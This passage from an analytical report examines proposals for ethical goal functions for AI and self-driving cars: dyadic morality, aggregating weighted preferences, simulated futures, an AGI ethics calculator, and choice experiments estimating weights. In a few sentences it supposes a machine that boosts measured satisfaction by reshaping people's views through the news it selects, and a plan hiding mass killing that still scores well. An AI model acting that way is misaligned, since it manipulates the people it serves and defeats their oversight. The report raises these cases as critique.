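If the theory is right, the function needs information about the agent, the act, the patient and the perceiver. The perceiver matters because people see harm in different acts. Whether someone sees a victim in angling, for example, depends on whether they believe that fish feel pain.

Aliman and Kester cite as evidence a reaction-time study by Schein and Gray, in which the time people took to describe an act as immoral predicted the time they took to categorise it as harmful. A shared template would explain this correlation, but so would differences in how clear the acts are. People would quickly classify murder as both immoral and harmful even if they used two unrelated mental processes.

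Moral foundations researchers, including Jonathan Haidt, object that people condemn some acts without perceiving any harm. In one of Haidt's examples, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. Many people think this is wrong, although the dog was already dead and nobody else suffers. The researchers attribute such reactions to concerns other than harm, such as purity, loyalty and respect for authority.

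Defenders of dyadic morality reply that people who condemn the family do perceive harm, for instance to the family's character or to society. This may be true, but if harm includes whatever people object to, the theory gives a designer very little guidance about what to measure. *Moral programming* also describes a rival theory, by McHugh and colleagues, in which people build moral categories from general mental processes that are not limited to harm.

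A designer does not have to settle this dispute. The function can have separate attributes for disloyalty or impurity, though this means estimating more weights. These attributes would rarely matter for a self-driving car but could matter a good deal for a robot that prepares bodies for burial.

### Character, rules and consequences

According to the agent-deed-consequence model, people evaluate the agent's character and intentions, whether the deed follows the rules, and how good or bad the consequences are. They then combine the three evaluations into a moral judgement. The model includes one component from each of the main families of ethical theory.

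Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, tested it on everyday driving. They surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school reaches a yellow light and either stops or speeds up. The child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In a second story, a man who is kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to an animal hospital, and either follows the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign. Each participant read one version of each story and rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10.

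All three components affected the ratings. In the school story, character accounted for about 15% of the variation, obeying the rule for 12%, and the consequences for 4%. A function that scored only outcomes would have left out the two components that had the largest effects.

The components did not simply add up, however. The table gives the average ratings by the parent's character and conduct.

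| | Sped up at the light | Stopped at the light |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Caring parent | 4.6 | 7.8 |

The abusive parent who sped up was rated 2.9. Stopping raised the abusive parent's rating by 1.8 points, and being caring raised the rating of a parent who sped up by 1.7. If these effects were additive, the caring parent who stopped would get 2.9 + 1.8 + 1.7 = 6.4, but the philosophers gave 7.8. A good outcome also raised the rating of caring parents by about 2.1 points, but that of abusive parents by only 0.8. Each of these interactions explained only 1% to 2% of the variation, so a plain sum would still be a fair first approximation for this story.

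The cat story produced no reliable pattern, and the model explained only about 8% of the variation in that story's ratings, compared with 49% for the school story. Pflanzer and colleagues suspect that the cat story did not convey the three components properly. Another possibility is that people do not care whether a driver likes stray dogs. Either way, the weights from one story did not carry over to the other, which is a problem because a car will meet far more than two kinds of situation.

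The philosophers' theoretical preferences made no detectable difference to how they weighted the components. However, only 37 of the participants fell into the deontological group, so the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the paper calls for tests on other populations and in other languages. The co-author Veljko Dubljević therefore goes too far in the press release, AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, when he says that utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists all reached the same conclusions and that "we can generalize the findings".

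Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge two more difficulties in applying the results to cars. First, the participants knew how each trip had ended, whereas a car has to act before the outcome is known, so its function must use the risks of an action instead of its consequences. Second, the drivers in the stories were human, and a car has no character, though the purpose of a journey might play a similar part. People may accept more risk from a car that is taking an injured passenger to hospital than from one whose passenger is late for lunch. If so, the function needs the reason for each journey as an input, and passengers may not want to disclose it.

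People may also hold machines to a different standard. Aliman and Kester cite a study in which people considered crashes involving self-driving cars more severe than similar crashes involving human drivers, whatever the cause. A goal function based only on ratings of human drivers would not reflect this difference.

### Exceptions to rules

Even a simple rule has exceptions that are hard to list. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 301 people about 25 situations in which someone wants to skip a line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. One customer has dropped a spoon and needs another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one just wants to buy a soda.

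The share of participants who approved of cutting in line varied gradually from one situation to the next. The rule "no cutting in line" can't explain this, and participants also accepted many of the exceptions to it. A more refined rule, that people may skip the line if they don't want its main service, such as buying food at a deli, wouldn't produce gradual variation either. This doesn't prove that each individual reasons flexibly, because people who each followed a different rigid rule could together produce the same pattern.

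Awad and colleagues also asked how much each situation would help or hurt the person cutting in, the people at the front, middle and back of the line, and everyone in line combined. They also asked what would happen if everybody in the same situation skipped the line. Answers to this last question were the most strongly related to whether people approved. The benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect. Judgements about cutting in at the airport sometimes differed from those about the deli and the bathroom.

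These results rule out some simple rules, but they do not rule out a weighted sum of the features. Such a sum can also produce gradual variation, and Awad and colleagues did not compare it with the judgements. They propose a network in which the situation affects people's estimates of who gains and who loses, and both the situation and these estimates can affect the final judgement. This would let a machine apply a rule directly in some situations and consider the consequences in others.

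The question of what would happen if everybody did the same also shows a limit of scoring transitions. A transition, such as one person fetching a spoon, consists of a starting state, an action and a result, so it doesn't include what would happen in an imaginary world where everybody did it. In equation 1, this information can enter through the perceiver's mental state, because Maria may think about it while she judges. If a designer builds a function only from measurable features of the event, the function will leave this information out unless someone adds it as a separate attribute and finds a way to estimate it.

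### Do richer inputs escape Arrhenius's theorem?

Aliman and Kester claim that Arrhenius's impossibility theorem does not apply to functions that take the perceiver's mental state into account. They return to the repugnant conclusion to argue that the ranking of two populations depends on the starting point. People today dislike the idea of preferring Z, the huge population with lives barely worth living, to A, the smaller and very happy one. But people in a world that already resembled Z might find it repugnant to prefer A, because getting there could require almost everyone to die out or be killed.

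The example, much like the bicycle one, is a good reason to include the starting state. But this report's own analysis, which follows, suggests that including it does not avoid the theorem.

If Maria is judging today, from the world as it is, then the perceiver, the time and the starting state are all fixed. Each population reachable from that state gets the score Maria gives to the transition that leads to it. If several actions lead to the same population, it gets the highest of their scores. Every reachable population then has a number, so the populations can always be ranked completely and consistently.

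Suppose the reachable populations include P, Q, R, S and T from the earlier table, and the two others that the proof uses. The first four comparisons require Maria to score P at least as high as T, but the fifth requires her to score T higher than P. No scores can meet both requirements, so her function violates at least one of Arrhenius's conditions, whatever she was feeling when she gave the scores. With another perceiver or starting state, the function might violate a different condition, but a machine making a decision has only one starting state and one version of its function.

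The contradiction disappears if some of these populations cannot be brought about. But that would protect a total utilitarian's function just as well, so it is not an advantage of using richer inputs.

The richer inputs do help in another way. Arrhenius's conditions compare populations by welfare alone, with everything else equal. Maria might score T below P because reaching T would involve mass killing, and few people would object to breaking a condition for that reason. But if all the populations could come about peacefully, through different birth rates over many centuries, she would have to give up one of the conditions on its merits, as a utilitarian does.

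This is awkward for the claim that the function models people's intuitions. If Maria finds all six conditions compelling, her intuitions are inconsistent, so a function that gives every transition a single number must misrepresent her on at least one comparison. An accurate model would need to leave some pairs of options unranked, or let an option's score depend on which other options are available. Aliman and Kester allow unranked pairs in *Moral programming*, provided the machine consults a person when it encounters one.

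## How could a society write such a function down?

Equation 1 gives one person's score for one event, and nobody could collect such scores from everybody for every possible event. Aliman and Kester therefore propose an approximation in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*. People say beforehand which features of an event matter to them and how much, and a formula uses their answers to score events that nobody has watched.

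### Four steps

The procedure covers one domain at a time, such as driving.

1. Society agrees on a validation measure, which will show whether the finished function works. It could be people's satisfaction with the machines over time, or the machines' contribution to lasting well-being.
2. Society agrees on a list of relevant attributes that scientists can measure. For driving, these might include the risk of injury, legality and the distress of bystanders.
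3. Each person builds a personal function by choosing attributes from the list and weighting them.
4. A formula adds the personal functions together.

The procedure resembles a vote in which each person spreads one ballot over several attributes. People can disagree about the weights as long as they accept the list, the formula and the validation measure. A panel of experts could instead try to write the function the public would have produced. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which legislators enact an agreed function and cars use it to choose, for example, a speed that suits the road, weather and traffic. A manufacturer facing a liability claim could then show how its car had applied the function.

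The first step, choosing a measure, involves more of the moral disagreement than it seems to. If society chooses well-being, a deontologist can still give promise-keeping a large weight. But if keeping promises makes people slightly worse off, the function will fail its test, and the deontologist's weights will look like the mistake. Choosing satisfaction introduces a different bias, since most people might be satisfied with cars that endanger a few cyclists.

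The third step depends on how researchers word the question. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester point out that people may want a machine to act differently from how they think they should act themselves. A father might feel entitled to swerve into a stranger to save his daughter, but not want every car to do the same for its passengers.

### Equation 2

The formula for the fourth step, in slightly simplified notation, is:

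U_Total(s, a, s') = Σ_n Σ_i w_n,i × f_n,i(C_i)

- U_Total(s, a, s') is society's score for a transition.
- n stands for a person, and Σ_n adds up the results for all N people who take part.
- C_i is a cluster, which contains either one attribute or several correlated ones, such as a car's speed and its braking distance. Σ_i adds up the results for all j clusters. The agreed list of clusters is called O.
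- w_n,i is the weight that person n gives to cluster i. Each person's weights add up to 1.
- f_n,i is a form function, a curve that person n chooses to turn the measurements in cluster i into a score. With a linear curve, every minute of travel time saved counts the same. With a concave one, the tenth minute counts for less than the first, and with a convex one it counts for more.

The machine takes the action with the highest total score. Legal rules can also act as constraints that remove some actions before scoring. A society therefore has to decide whether its self-driving cars should always obey a traffic law or weigh it against other considerations.

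Suppose a crowd leaving a concert spills onto the road. A car can cross the solid centre line to keep well clear (action a), or stay in its lane and creep past (action b). Action a scores 0.9 for avoiding harm and 0.2 for legality, while action b scores 0.4 and 1.0. Ben, Ann and Maria use these scores as they are, so Ben's score for action a is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

| | Weight on avoiding harm | Weight on legality | Score for a (cross the line) | Score for b (stay in lane) |
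|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Maria | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Total | | | 1.72 | 2.04 |

The car stays in its lane. Ben can't change this through his weights, because even if he put all his weight on avoiding harm, b would win by 1.98 to 1.79. But he also chooses his form functions. If he doubles his scale for harm, action a counts as 1.8 and b as 0.8. His weights still add up to 1, but his scores rise to 1.64 and 0.82. The totals become 2.53 for a and 2.40 for b, so the car crosses the line.

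The limit on weights gives everyone one vote only if everyone uses the same scale. Maria could respond by doubling her scale for legality, which would put b ahead again by 3.20 to 2.69, and Ben could then triple his.

An obvious remedy is to set a fixed range for the scores. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), which considers a car overtaking a vulnerable road user, keeps each stakeholder's score between 0 and 1. This would stop Ben from doubling his scale, but he could still choose a very steep curve that turns 0.9 into 1 and 0.4 into 0. Action a would then win by 1.81 to 1.68. Society would have to restrict the curves as well as the range, which would mean ignoring some real differences in how people value things.

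Engineers who set weights by hand face the same difficulty. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a driving system that learns from a reward with two active parts. One part encodes basic safety and has a weight of 0.3. The other comes from a reward model trained to predict what people prefer, and has a weight of 0.7. The paper calls human preferences the dominant signal, which is true only if both parts vary over similar ranges. If a collision subtracted 100 points from the safety part, and preference scores ran from −1 to 1, safety would dominate despite its smaller weight.

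### What the sum leaves out

When everyone uses the same linear scales, only the average weights affect the choice. In the example, the three people's weights add up to 1.6 for avoiding harm and 1.4 for legality. Three people who all chose weights of about 0.53 and 0.47 would have produced the same function.

This is awkward for Aliman and Kester, who want the function to reflect the variety of human moral judgement. They could reply that a car can take only one action, and that the average responds to everybody's weights. But the function doesn't record how much people disagree, so the car can't distinguish a contentious choice from an easy one. Letting people choose different curves doesn't solve this, because the sum of their curves for harm is just another curve, which a single person could have chosen. There are other ways to combine people's judgements, and *Aligned with Whom?* (2022)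 contrasts equal-weight sums with rules that favour the worst-off.

The formula also scores each cluster separately, so it can account for the interaction between legality and injury only if both are in the same cluster. But Aliman and Kester cluster attributes by correlation, and attributes can interact without being correlated. Speed and braking distance rise together, so they belong in one cluster. Legality and injury might be uncorrelated in the traffic data, even though people care less about one when the other is at stake.

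Most seriously, the approximation loses much of equation 1's protection against perverse instantiation. Maria now only chooses weights and never sees plans such as the secret genocide, so that plan gets a low score only if the attributes include killing or something that reliably accompanies it.

### Simulated futures

Aliman and Kester propose testing a function before deployment, which could restore some of this protection. People would experience selected future events as films, immersive audio stories or virtual reality, while researchers measured how they felt.

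The proposal rests on a distinction between what people choose and what they experience. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, Aliman and Kester warn against reading people's values from large records of their behaviour, because biases can lead people to choose things that do not make them better off. Asking people to imagine a future event avoids this problem but relies on their poor predictions of their own feelings. A simulation lets researchers record feelings as they occur. Equation 3 adds them up:

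U_TotalAS(s, a, s') ≈ Σ_n ∫ I_n(t) dt, from t₀ to T

I_n(t) is the valence of person n's feelings at time t, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant they are. The integral adds up one person's valence from the start of the simulation, t₀, to its end, T, and Σ_n adds up the results for everyone. AS stands for "artificially simulated".

For example, Maria watches a one-minute film of the car creeping past the crowd. On a scale from −10 to 10, she feels +1 for the first 40 seconds, then −4 for 20 seconds as a wing mirror brushes somebody's coat. Her total is 40 − 80 = −40.

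If the film ran at half speed and she felt the same throughout, her total would be −80, although the event would be no worse. Dividing by the length of the film would correct this, but then an hour of misery would score the same as a minute of it. Ben's scale is a problem here too, since people may use the same numbers for feelings of different strength.

Unpleasant feelings are also probably a poor measure of wrongness. A film of a surgeon amputating a crushed leg is hard to watch even though the surgeon is doing nothing wrong, and viewers can enjoy watching a charming swindler until the victim finds out. People's moral reactions affect how they feel, but so do squeamishness, boredom and the film's music. Asking viewers afterwards whether the action was acceptable would separate some of these causes, but it would bring back the biases that the simulation was designed to avoid.

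The results also depend on what the film-makers include. A film of the survivors' happy lives after the secret genocide would get an excellent score, unless a world model predicted the killings and someone insisted on showing them.

Aliman and Kester hope that immersive simulations will also make people more empathetic, citing a study in which taking another person's perspective in virtual reality increased empathy for that person. The added empathy could improve moral judgement or distort it. Viewers who had spent ten minutes as a cyclist might favour cyclists over pedestrians, whose position they hadn't experienced. Their judgements would also no longer represent those of a public that hadn't seen the simulation.

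Finally, equations 2 and 3 can give conflicting results. Equation 2 ranks staying in lane above crossing the line, but the audience might find the film of staying in lane much more distressing. Aliman and Kester do not say which result should prevail.

### Revision after deployment

Once the machines are in use, society checks the function against the measure it chose in the first step. Fixing the measure in advance makes it harder for a manufacturer or a government to pick a flattering one later. Besides satisfaction and well-being, Aliman and Kester suggest measuring how much harm people perceive, as dyadic morality defines harm.

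These measures may be weak evidence about the function itself. A country's well-being also depends on wages, illness and much else, so the effect of changing how cars weigh legality would probably be undetectable. Satisfaction with the cars is a more sensitive measure, but it also depends on their price and comfort. A trial of two functions in similar cities would give clearer evidence than a national trend.

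Society then revises the function and the cycle repeats. Aliman and Kester call this a socio-technological feedback loop. The revision can change more than the weights. Psychologists may find a better measure of well-being, and according to *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, society may even replace the final goal.

*Moral programming* assigns the parts of this loop to different institutions. The legislature makes the law, and the organisation that operates the machine writes a function within it. The manufacturer tests the system for safety and security. The machine reports counterfactuals, which are descriptions of alternative actions and their predicted outcomes. Auditors and courts can use these reports to investigate a decision after an accident.

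A smaller loop runs directly between the operator and the machine, and its weakness is that people react slowly. Aliman and Kester recall Wiener's example of an automated bottle factory that maximises production. Unsaleable bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped the factory six months earlier. A fleet of self-driving cars could similarly make millions of questionable decisions before anyone understood the reports.

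As a remedy, they suggest feeding people's bodily signals into the function in real time. They acknowledge this would be costly and could threaten privacy and security. The signals would also be ambiguous, because a passenger late for a flight may be as agitated as one who has just seen a child run into the road.

Revising the function also lets machines influence the standard by which people judge them. If self-driving cars pass close to cyclists for several years, people may come to see this as normal and approve of it in the next survey.

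### Engineered agreement

Equation 2 would be easier to write if people agreed more, and Aliman and Kester hope they would if everyone were thriving. They imagine two utopias. In the first, which Aliman and Kester admit may seem unrealistic, all people and machines act according to everybody's ethical intuitions. In the second, everybody has high well-being, and machines treat promoting people's well-being as the most valuable kind of event.

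They argue that the second utopia could gradually turn into the first, because thriving people would have more similar inputs to equation 1. They therefore suggest making well-being society's overall goal, hoping that the second utopia becomes a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

One weakness of this argument is that similar inputs lead to similar judgements only if people process them in the same way, and m_x in equation 1 can differ from person to person. The inputs might not converge either, since people may find the close relationships and sense of purpose that the PERMA model counts in communities with opposite moral views, and a flourishing community may hold its views more firmly. Aliman and Kester themselves describe a "dyadic loop", in which social discussion changes how much harm people perceive and their judgements become more polarised over time.

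If judgements did converge, it would matter how. When two villages stop arguing over water because a new reservoir supplies enough for both, nobody has lost anything. But a machine that maximised satisfaction could also succeed by changing what people want, for example by selecting the news they see. A survey of satisfaction could not show whether people were satisfied because the machine had adapted to them or because it had changed what they wanted.

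Aliman and Kester target well-being and hope that agreement will follow, which is much safer than rewarding agreement directly, and they do not propose manipulation. But they also present reducing the variety of moral judgements as a way to make the function robust. An organisation that adopted this strategy would benefit from having fewer dissenters, however that came about. Early opponents of slavery were a minority in societies that largely accepted it, and silencing them would have been the quickest way to increase agreement.

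A designer could guard against this by scoring any action that changes people's moral views according to the views they held beforehand. The machine would then gain nothing by making people easier to please. But the function would keep using the old views, at least until the next revision, even when people had changed their minds for good reasons.

### The 2022 restatement

In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester put more emphasis on human fallibility and less on any particular formula. They begin with what they call the moral chunking problem. A machine receives a stream of data in which the events that people would judge are not marked. Infants have a similar difficulty with speech, where the boundaries between words are not obvious at first.

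The framework describes each event through the four elements that dyadic morality requires: a perceiver, an agent, an action and a patient. Users or society fill these in. A virtue ethicist could specify attributes mainly for the agent, a deontologist for the action, and a utilitarian for the patient. The owner of a household robot might adjust its moral model personally, whereas a car on public roads would ideally have to stay within the law. A weighted sum such as equation 2 is one option. Others include written rules, legal requirements and United Nations goals.

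This flexibility keeps the framework from depending on equation 2 but gives a legislature less guidance on how to combine people's views. The framework is also not entirely neutral among ethical theories. Aliman and Kester warn that classical utilitarian functions are unsafe for high-stakes decisions because of the impossibility theorems, so a society of convinced utilitarians could not simply use its own theory as the goal function.

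People must be able to revise whatever they enter. One reason is that designers need to know the options and the relevant attributes when they write the function, but people often solve moral problems by inventing a new option. Suppose a flood-response system has to choose which of two villages to flood. An engineer might remember a disused canal that could carry the water away from both. Language models now readily suggest options that nobody listed, although Aliman and Kester wrote in 2022 that AI systems could not create options in this way. Even if a model suggested the canal, the function would have to score it on attributes that people chose before anyone had thought of using it.

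### An ethics calculator

*Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an ethics calculator in which one person sets the numbers. It is meant for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could handle most intellectual tasks. The developer wants the AGI to choose the action with the greatest expected long-term value, which includes positive experiences, the support of life and respect for rights.

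The calculator uses two lists, one of ways to destroy value and one of ways to build it. Complex events combine items from the lists. Arson, for instance, destroys property and violates property rights, and may also cause pain or death. The user estimates the details of each item, such as who was in harm's way, and equations convert these estimates into weights. The calculator then adds up the weights for each option and recommends the one with the best total.

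The developer chose the relative weights by "feel", to match personal intuitions about cases such as trolley problems. The resulting function includes some strong moral positions, such as that pleasure counts for at least 1,000 times less than pain, and that animals have no rights, although their lives have value. It also implies that a bystander should not divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, because killing the one would violate that person's rights, while letting the five die would violate nobody's.

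Enough small harms can add up to outweigh a death, a problem that also affects equation 2. The developer imagines a switch that kills one person if flipped. If nobody flips it, everyone in the world gets a pinch. Suppose a death counts as 1,000 points of harm and a pinch as a millionth of a point. Eight billion pinches then add up to 8,000 points, so killing the person does less total harm. The calculator avoids this result by leaving out harms that the people affected would not want it to count. If nine in ten people would rather be pinched than have someone die for their comfort, the remaining pinches add up to only 800 points and the person lives. Equation 2 could give a similar result if people used a concave curve, so that each additional pinch counted for less.

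The calculator avoids Ben and Maria's disputes over scale only because it has one author and Maria has no say. Its advantage is that it is specific, so anyone who reads its assumptions can object that, say, animals deserve more protection. Equation 2, by contrast, leaves every weight and attribute blank, and in 2019 Aliman and Kester left the first experiments to future work.

The developer tests the weights by looking for "crazy" recommendations and reports none that were wildly counterintuitive, but admits trying very few cases. Weights could pass this test and still be wrong. In the concert example, staying in lane wins for any average weight on avoiding harm below about 0.62, so agreeing with that choice gives no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.6, even though those two weights could lead to opposite actions in the next case. The developer expects that only limited ranges of weights would avoid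 counterintuitive results, but finding those ranges would take many more judgements, from many more people, and a method of estimating weights from them.

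## Can the weights be estimated from people's choices?

The ethics calculator's developer set its weights by intuition. Researchers can instead estimate weights with a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options described by the same attributes, such as legality. Researchers infer how much legality matters to participants from how often they give it up to get something else, so participants never have to state its importance themselves.

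### How choices become weights

Researchers usually analyse such choices with a logit model. It adds up the weights of each option's attributes to get a score, V, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts that half of people will choose each option. If one option's score is higher by 1, the model predicts that 73% will choose it. This rises to 88% for a lead of 2 and 95% for a lead of 3. The randomness represents everything the model leaves out, such as moods, mistakes and differences between people.

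Suppose two options differ only in that one breaks a traffic rule, and 73 people in 100 choose the legal one. The weight of breaking the rule is then about −1. In another pair, 82 in 100 reject an option because it causes a small fracture, which gives the fracture a weight of about −1.5. The model can now predict a choice nobody has faced, between breaking the rule and causing the fracture. Breaking the rule scores 0.5 higher, so about 62% of people should prefer it. In a real experiment the options differ in several attributes at once, and a computer searches for the weights that make all the observed answers most probable.

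Estimating the weights from people's choices works only if the choices involve trade-offs between attributes. If two options differed only in a scratch to the car's paint, nearly everyone would spare the paint, and the scratch would get a huge weight. Its weight would become small only if people could also choose between a scratch and an injury, and never accepted the injury to avoid the scratch.

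The size of the weights also depends on how consistently people answer. If they choose more erratically, all the weights shrink towards zero, even if their priorities stay the same. Researchers can therefore compare weights within a model but not between models.

### Which attributes to weigh

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of attributes by adapting the principles of biomedical ethics, which guide decisions such as which patient gets a scarce medicine. They then asked 100 people recruited on campus how relevant each attribute was in a series of traffic scenarios.

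They built the scenarios around 11 instances of the attributes, such as a pedestrian's profession, a disability or a delay. Each instance appeared in a critical scenario, where serious harm was likely, and in a non-critical one, which resembled ordinary driving. In one critical scenario, an empty car with defective brakes approaches a cashier and a lawyer on a crosswalk. The table gives the relevance ratings, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

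| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility of the person harmed | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings (how much of a full life the person has had) | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
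| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

These figures overstate how much the attributes usually matter. When an attribute had several relevant scenarios, Gros and colleagues kept the highest average, because they wanted to know whether the attribute was ever relevant. The two kinds of scenario differed most clearly in physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car. Participants split almost evenly on whether the list of attributes was complete, and their suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency.

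Ratings like these cannot serve as weights. In ordinary driving, damage to the car scored almost as high as physical harm, but that does not mean people would accept a broken arm to prevent damage to a bumper.

### A function for cars

The same group then ran a discrete choice experiment, reported in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, December 2025). They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university and analysed the answers of 87, excluding two who failed attention checks. Each participant answered 24 questions drawn at random from a set of 30. For each question, participants chose the more appropriate of two actions by a car, or neither.

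The descriptions used six attributes with four levels each. Environmental harm was new, and Gros and colleagues say the other five had consistently ranked as the most relevant in earlier experiments. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ratings above. Perceived vulnerability, which is not among the six attributes, scored higher in those ratings than responsibility, fair innings and legality in both kinds of scenario. A function that omits perceived vulnerability can't give extra protection to a pedestrian in a wheelchair.

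The resulting function has two stages. The car first sorts its options into a low-harm group (no injury or a minor one) and a high-harm group (a severe injury or a death). If the options are in different groups, it takes the low-harm one, whatever its other attributes. If they are in the same group, it adds up each option's weights and takes the option with the higher total. The weights come from two logit models, one for critical and one for non-critical scenarios.

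| Attribute | Level | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None | – | 1.09 |
| | Minor injury | – | −0.03 |
| | Severe injury | 0.45 | – |
| | Death | −0.70 | – |
| Psychological harm | No distress | – | 0.02 |
| | Low distress | – | −0.19 |
| | Moderate distress | −0.99 | −0.53 |
| | Severe trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Responsibility of the person harmed | Full | 0 | −0.23 |
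| | Partial | −1.40 | −0.34 |
| | None | −1.89 | −0.72 |
| | Pushed or otherwise a victim | −1.47 | −0.91 |
| Fair innings | Over 80 | 0 | −0.48 |
| | 50 to 70 | −0.33 | −0.29 |
| | 20 to 49 | −1.77 | −0.63 |
| | Child | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Legality | Fully legal | 0 | 0.02 |
| | Minor infraction | −1.71 | −0.58 |
| | Moderate infraction | −1.24 | −0.65 |
| | Severe violation | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | 0 | −0.34 |
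| | Low | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| | Moderate | −0.41 | −0.54 |
| | High | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Only the gaps between levels of the same attribute affect a choice between two actions. So the positive weight on severe injury in critical scenarios means that participants preferred it to a death, whose weight is 1.15 lower, not that they approved of it.

Within each model, legality matters more relative to responsibility when little is at stake. In critical scenarios, the gap between a legal action and a severe violation is about as large as the gap between harming someone fully responsible and harming someone with no responsibility. In non-critical scenarios, the legality gap is about twice the responsibility gap, which agrees with the earlier ratings.

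The experiment did not test the first-stage rule, because no question offered a choice between the two harm groups. Gros and colleagues kept the groups apart because participants in a pilot study had put physical harm before everything else, which would have hidden the effects of the other attributes. The rule probably gives the right answer in most cases, but it has the same fault as the rule to protect people "at all costs". A car that strictly followed the first-stage rule would run any red light and wreck any amount of property to reduce a disabling injury to a small fracture.

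### A death preferred to an injury

Suppose a car can either kill a person over 80 who ran into the road, causing severe trauma, or severely injure a blameless adult aged 20 to 49, causing moderate distress. Both actions are legal and do minimal environmental harm. Death and severe injury are both in the high-harm group, so the first-stage rule doesn't settle the case and the choice depends on the critical weights.

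| | Kill the older person | Injure the younger adult |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | −0.70 | 0.45 |
| Psychological harm | −1.54 | −0.99 |
| Responsibility | 0 | −1.89 |
| Fair innings | 0 | −1.77 |
| Total | −2.24 | −4.20 |

The function chooses the death by a margin of 1.96, so the model predicts that about 88% of people would agree. This estimate leaves out the model's constants, which allow for a tendency to favour the first or second option on the page and would change the figure by a few percentage points.

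Participants probably would not have guessed this from their stated views. All of them said that a car should always take physical harm into account, while only 15% said the same of responsibility and 10% said it of fair innings. But in the function, the victim's responsibility and age together contribute 3.66 points to the comparison, while the difference between a death and a severe injury contributes only 1.15.

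Some participants reasoned in much the same way, so the result isn't just a product of the arithmetic. When Gros and colleagues asked people to explain their choices, some said they would rather let a person over 80 die than leave a child with lifelong post-traumatic stress. Others doubted whether it was fair for people to suffer worse injuries because they were more to blame.

A legislature might object to the result on principle. The German guidelines, for example, would forbid the car from considering age. Deleting the age weights raises the injury's score to −2.43, still slightly below the death's −2.24. The function chooses the injury only if responsibility is deleted too. Anyone with the table can check this in a minute, as advocates of explicit functions hope. Doing it properly would require refitting the model, because the remaining weights would change.

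The predicted 88% agreement is also much less certain than it looks. The weight for harming someone aged 20 to 49 has a standard error of 0.63, so its true value could be two standard errors, or 1.26, closer to zero. That change alone would lower the predicted agreement to about 67%.

### How good is the fit?

Gros and colleagues tested their models with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the answers into five parts, fitted the models to four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. On average, the models correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 66.6% across the five parts.

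The test was easier than predicting choices in new situations. The five parts contained 417 or 418 answers each, so the researchers must have split the data by individual answer rather than by dilemma. The models therefore predicted one person's answer to a dilemma after learning from other people's answers to it.

Another measure of fit, McFadden's rho-squared, was 0.43 for critical scenarios and 0.46 for non-critical ones. These values are less impressive than they look, because they measure improvement over a baseline that treats all three options as equally likely, and participants chose neither action only 3.4% of the time. A model that used only that rate and split the remaining probability equally between the two actions would score about 0.26.

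The critical weights are based on little data. Only 12 of the 30 questions were critical, too few to determine the 14 gaps between levels that the model has to estimate, so the estimates also depend on the few occasions when someone chose neither action. This may explain some odd results. Briefly crossing into a bus lane has a worse weight than speeding through a residential area, and harming an adult under 50 has a worse weight than harming a child.

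The estimated weights are also heavily correlated, so an error in one tends to come with an error in another. Correlations were above 0.8 in absolute value for 13 pairs of critical weights and 30 pairs of non-critical ones. These correlations arise largely from which levels appeared together in the questions, and they mostly show that the effects were hard to separate in this experiment. Gros and colleagues instead interpret some of them as moral connections, for example between severe trauma and the victim's responsibility.

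To reduce this problem, the researchers dropped or merged levels until each model had about 14 parameters instead of 23 or 25. The 63.8% accuracy is for these smaller models, but the weights in the table, which produced the death in the worked case, come from the larger ones.

Participants also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.29 in this study, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. If both actions were equally popular overall, an alpha of 0.29 would mean that two randomly chosen participants agreed on about 65% of the questions. This disagreement puts a ceiling, known as the noise ceiling, on the accuracy of any model that makes one prediction per question, so an accuracy of 63.8% is a better result than it would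 be if participants were unanimous.

Gros and colleagues argue that the low alpha reflects real differences in values rather than careless answers. This is plausible, since participants passed attention checks and rarely refused to choose. But such differences weaken the claim that the function represents a society, because even the members of this narrow group disagreed about priorities.

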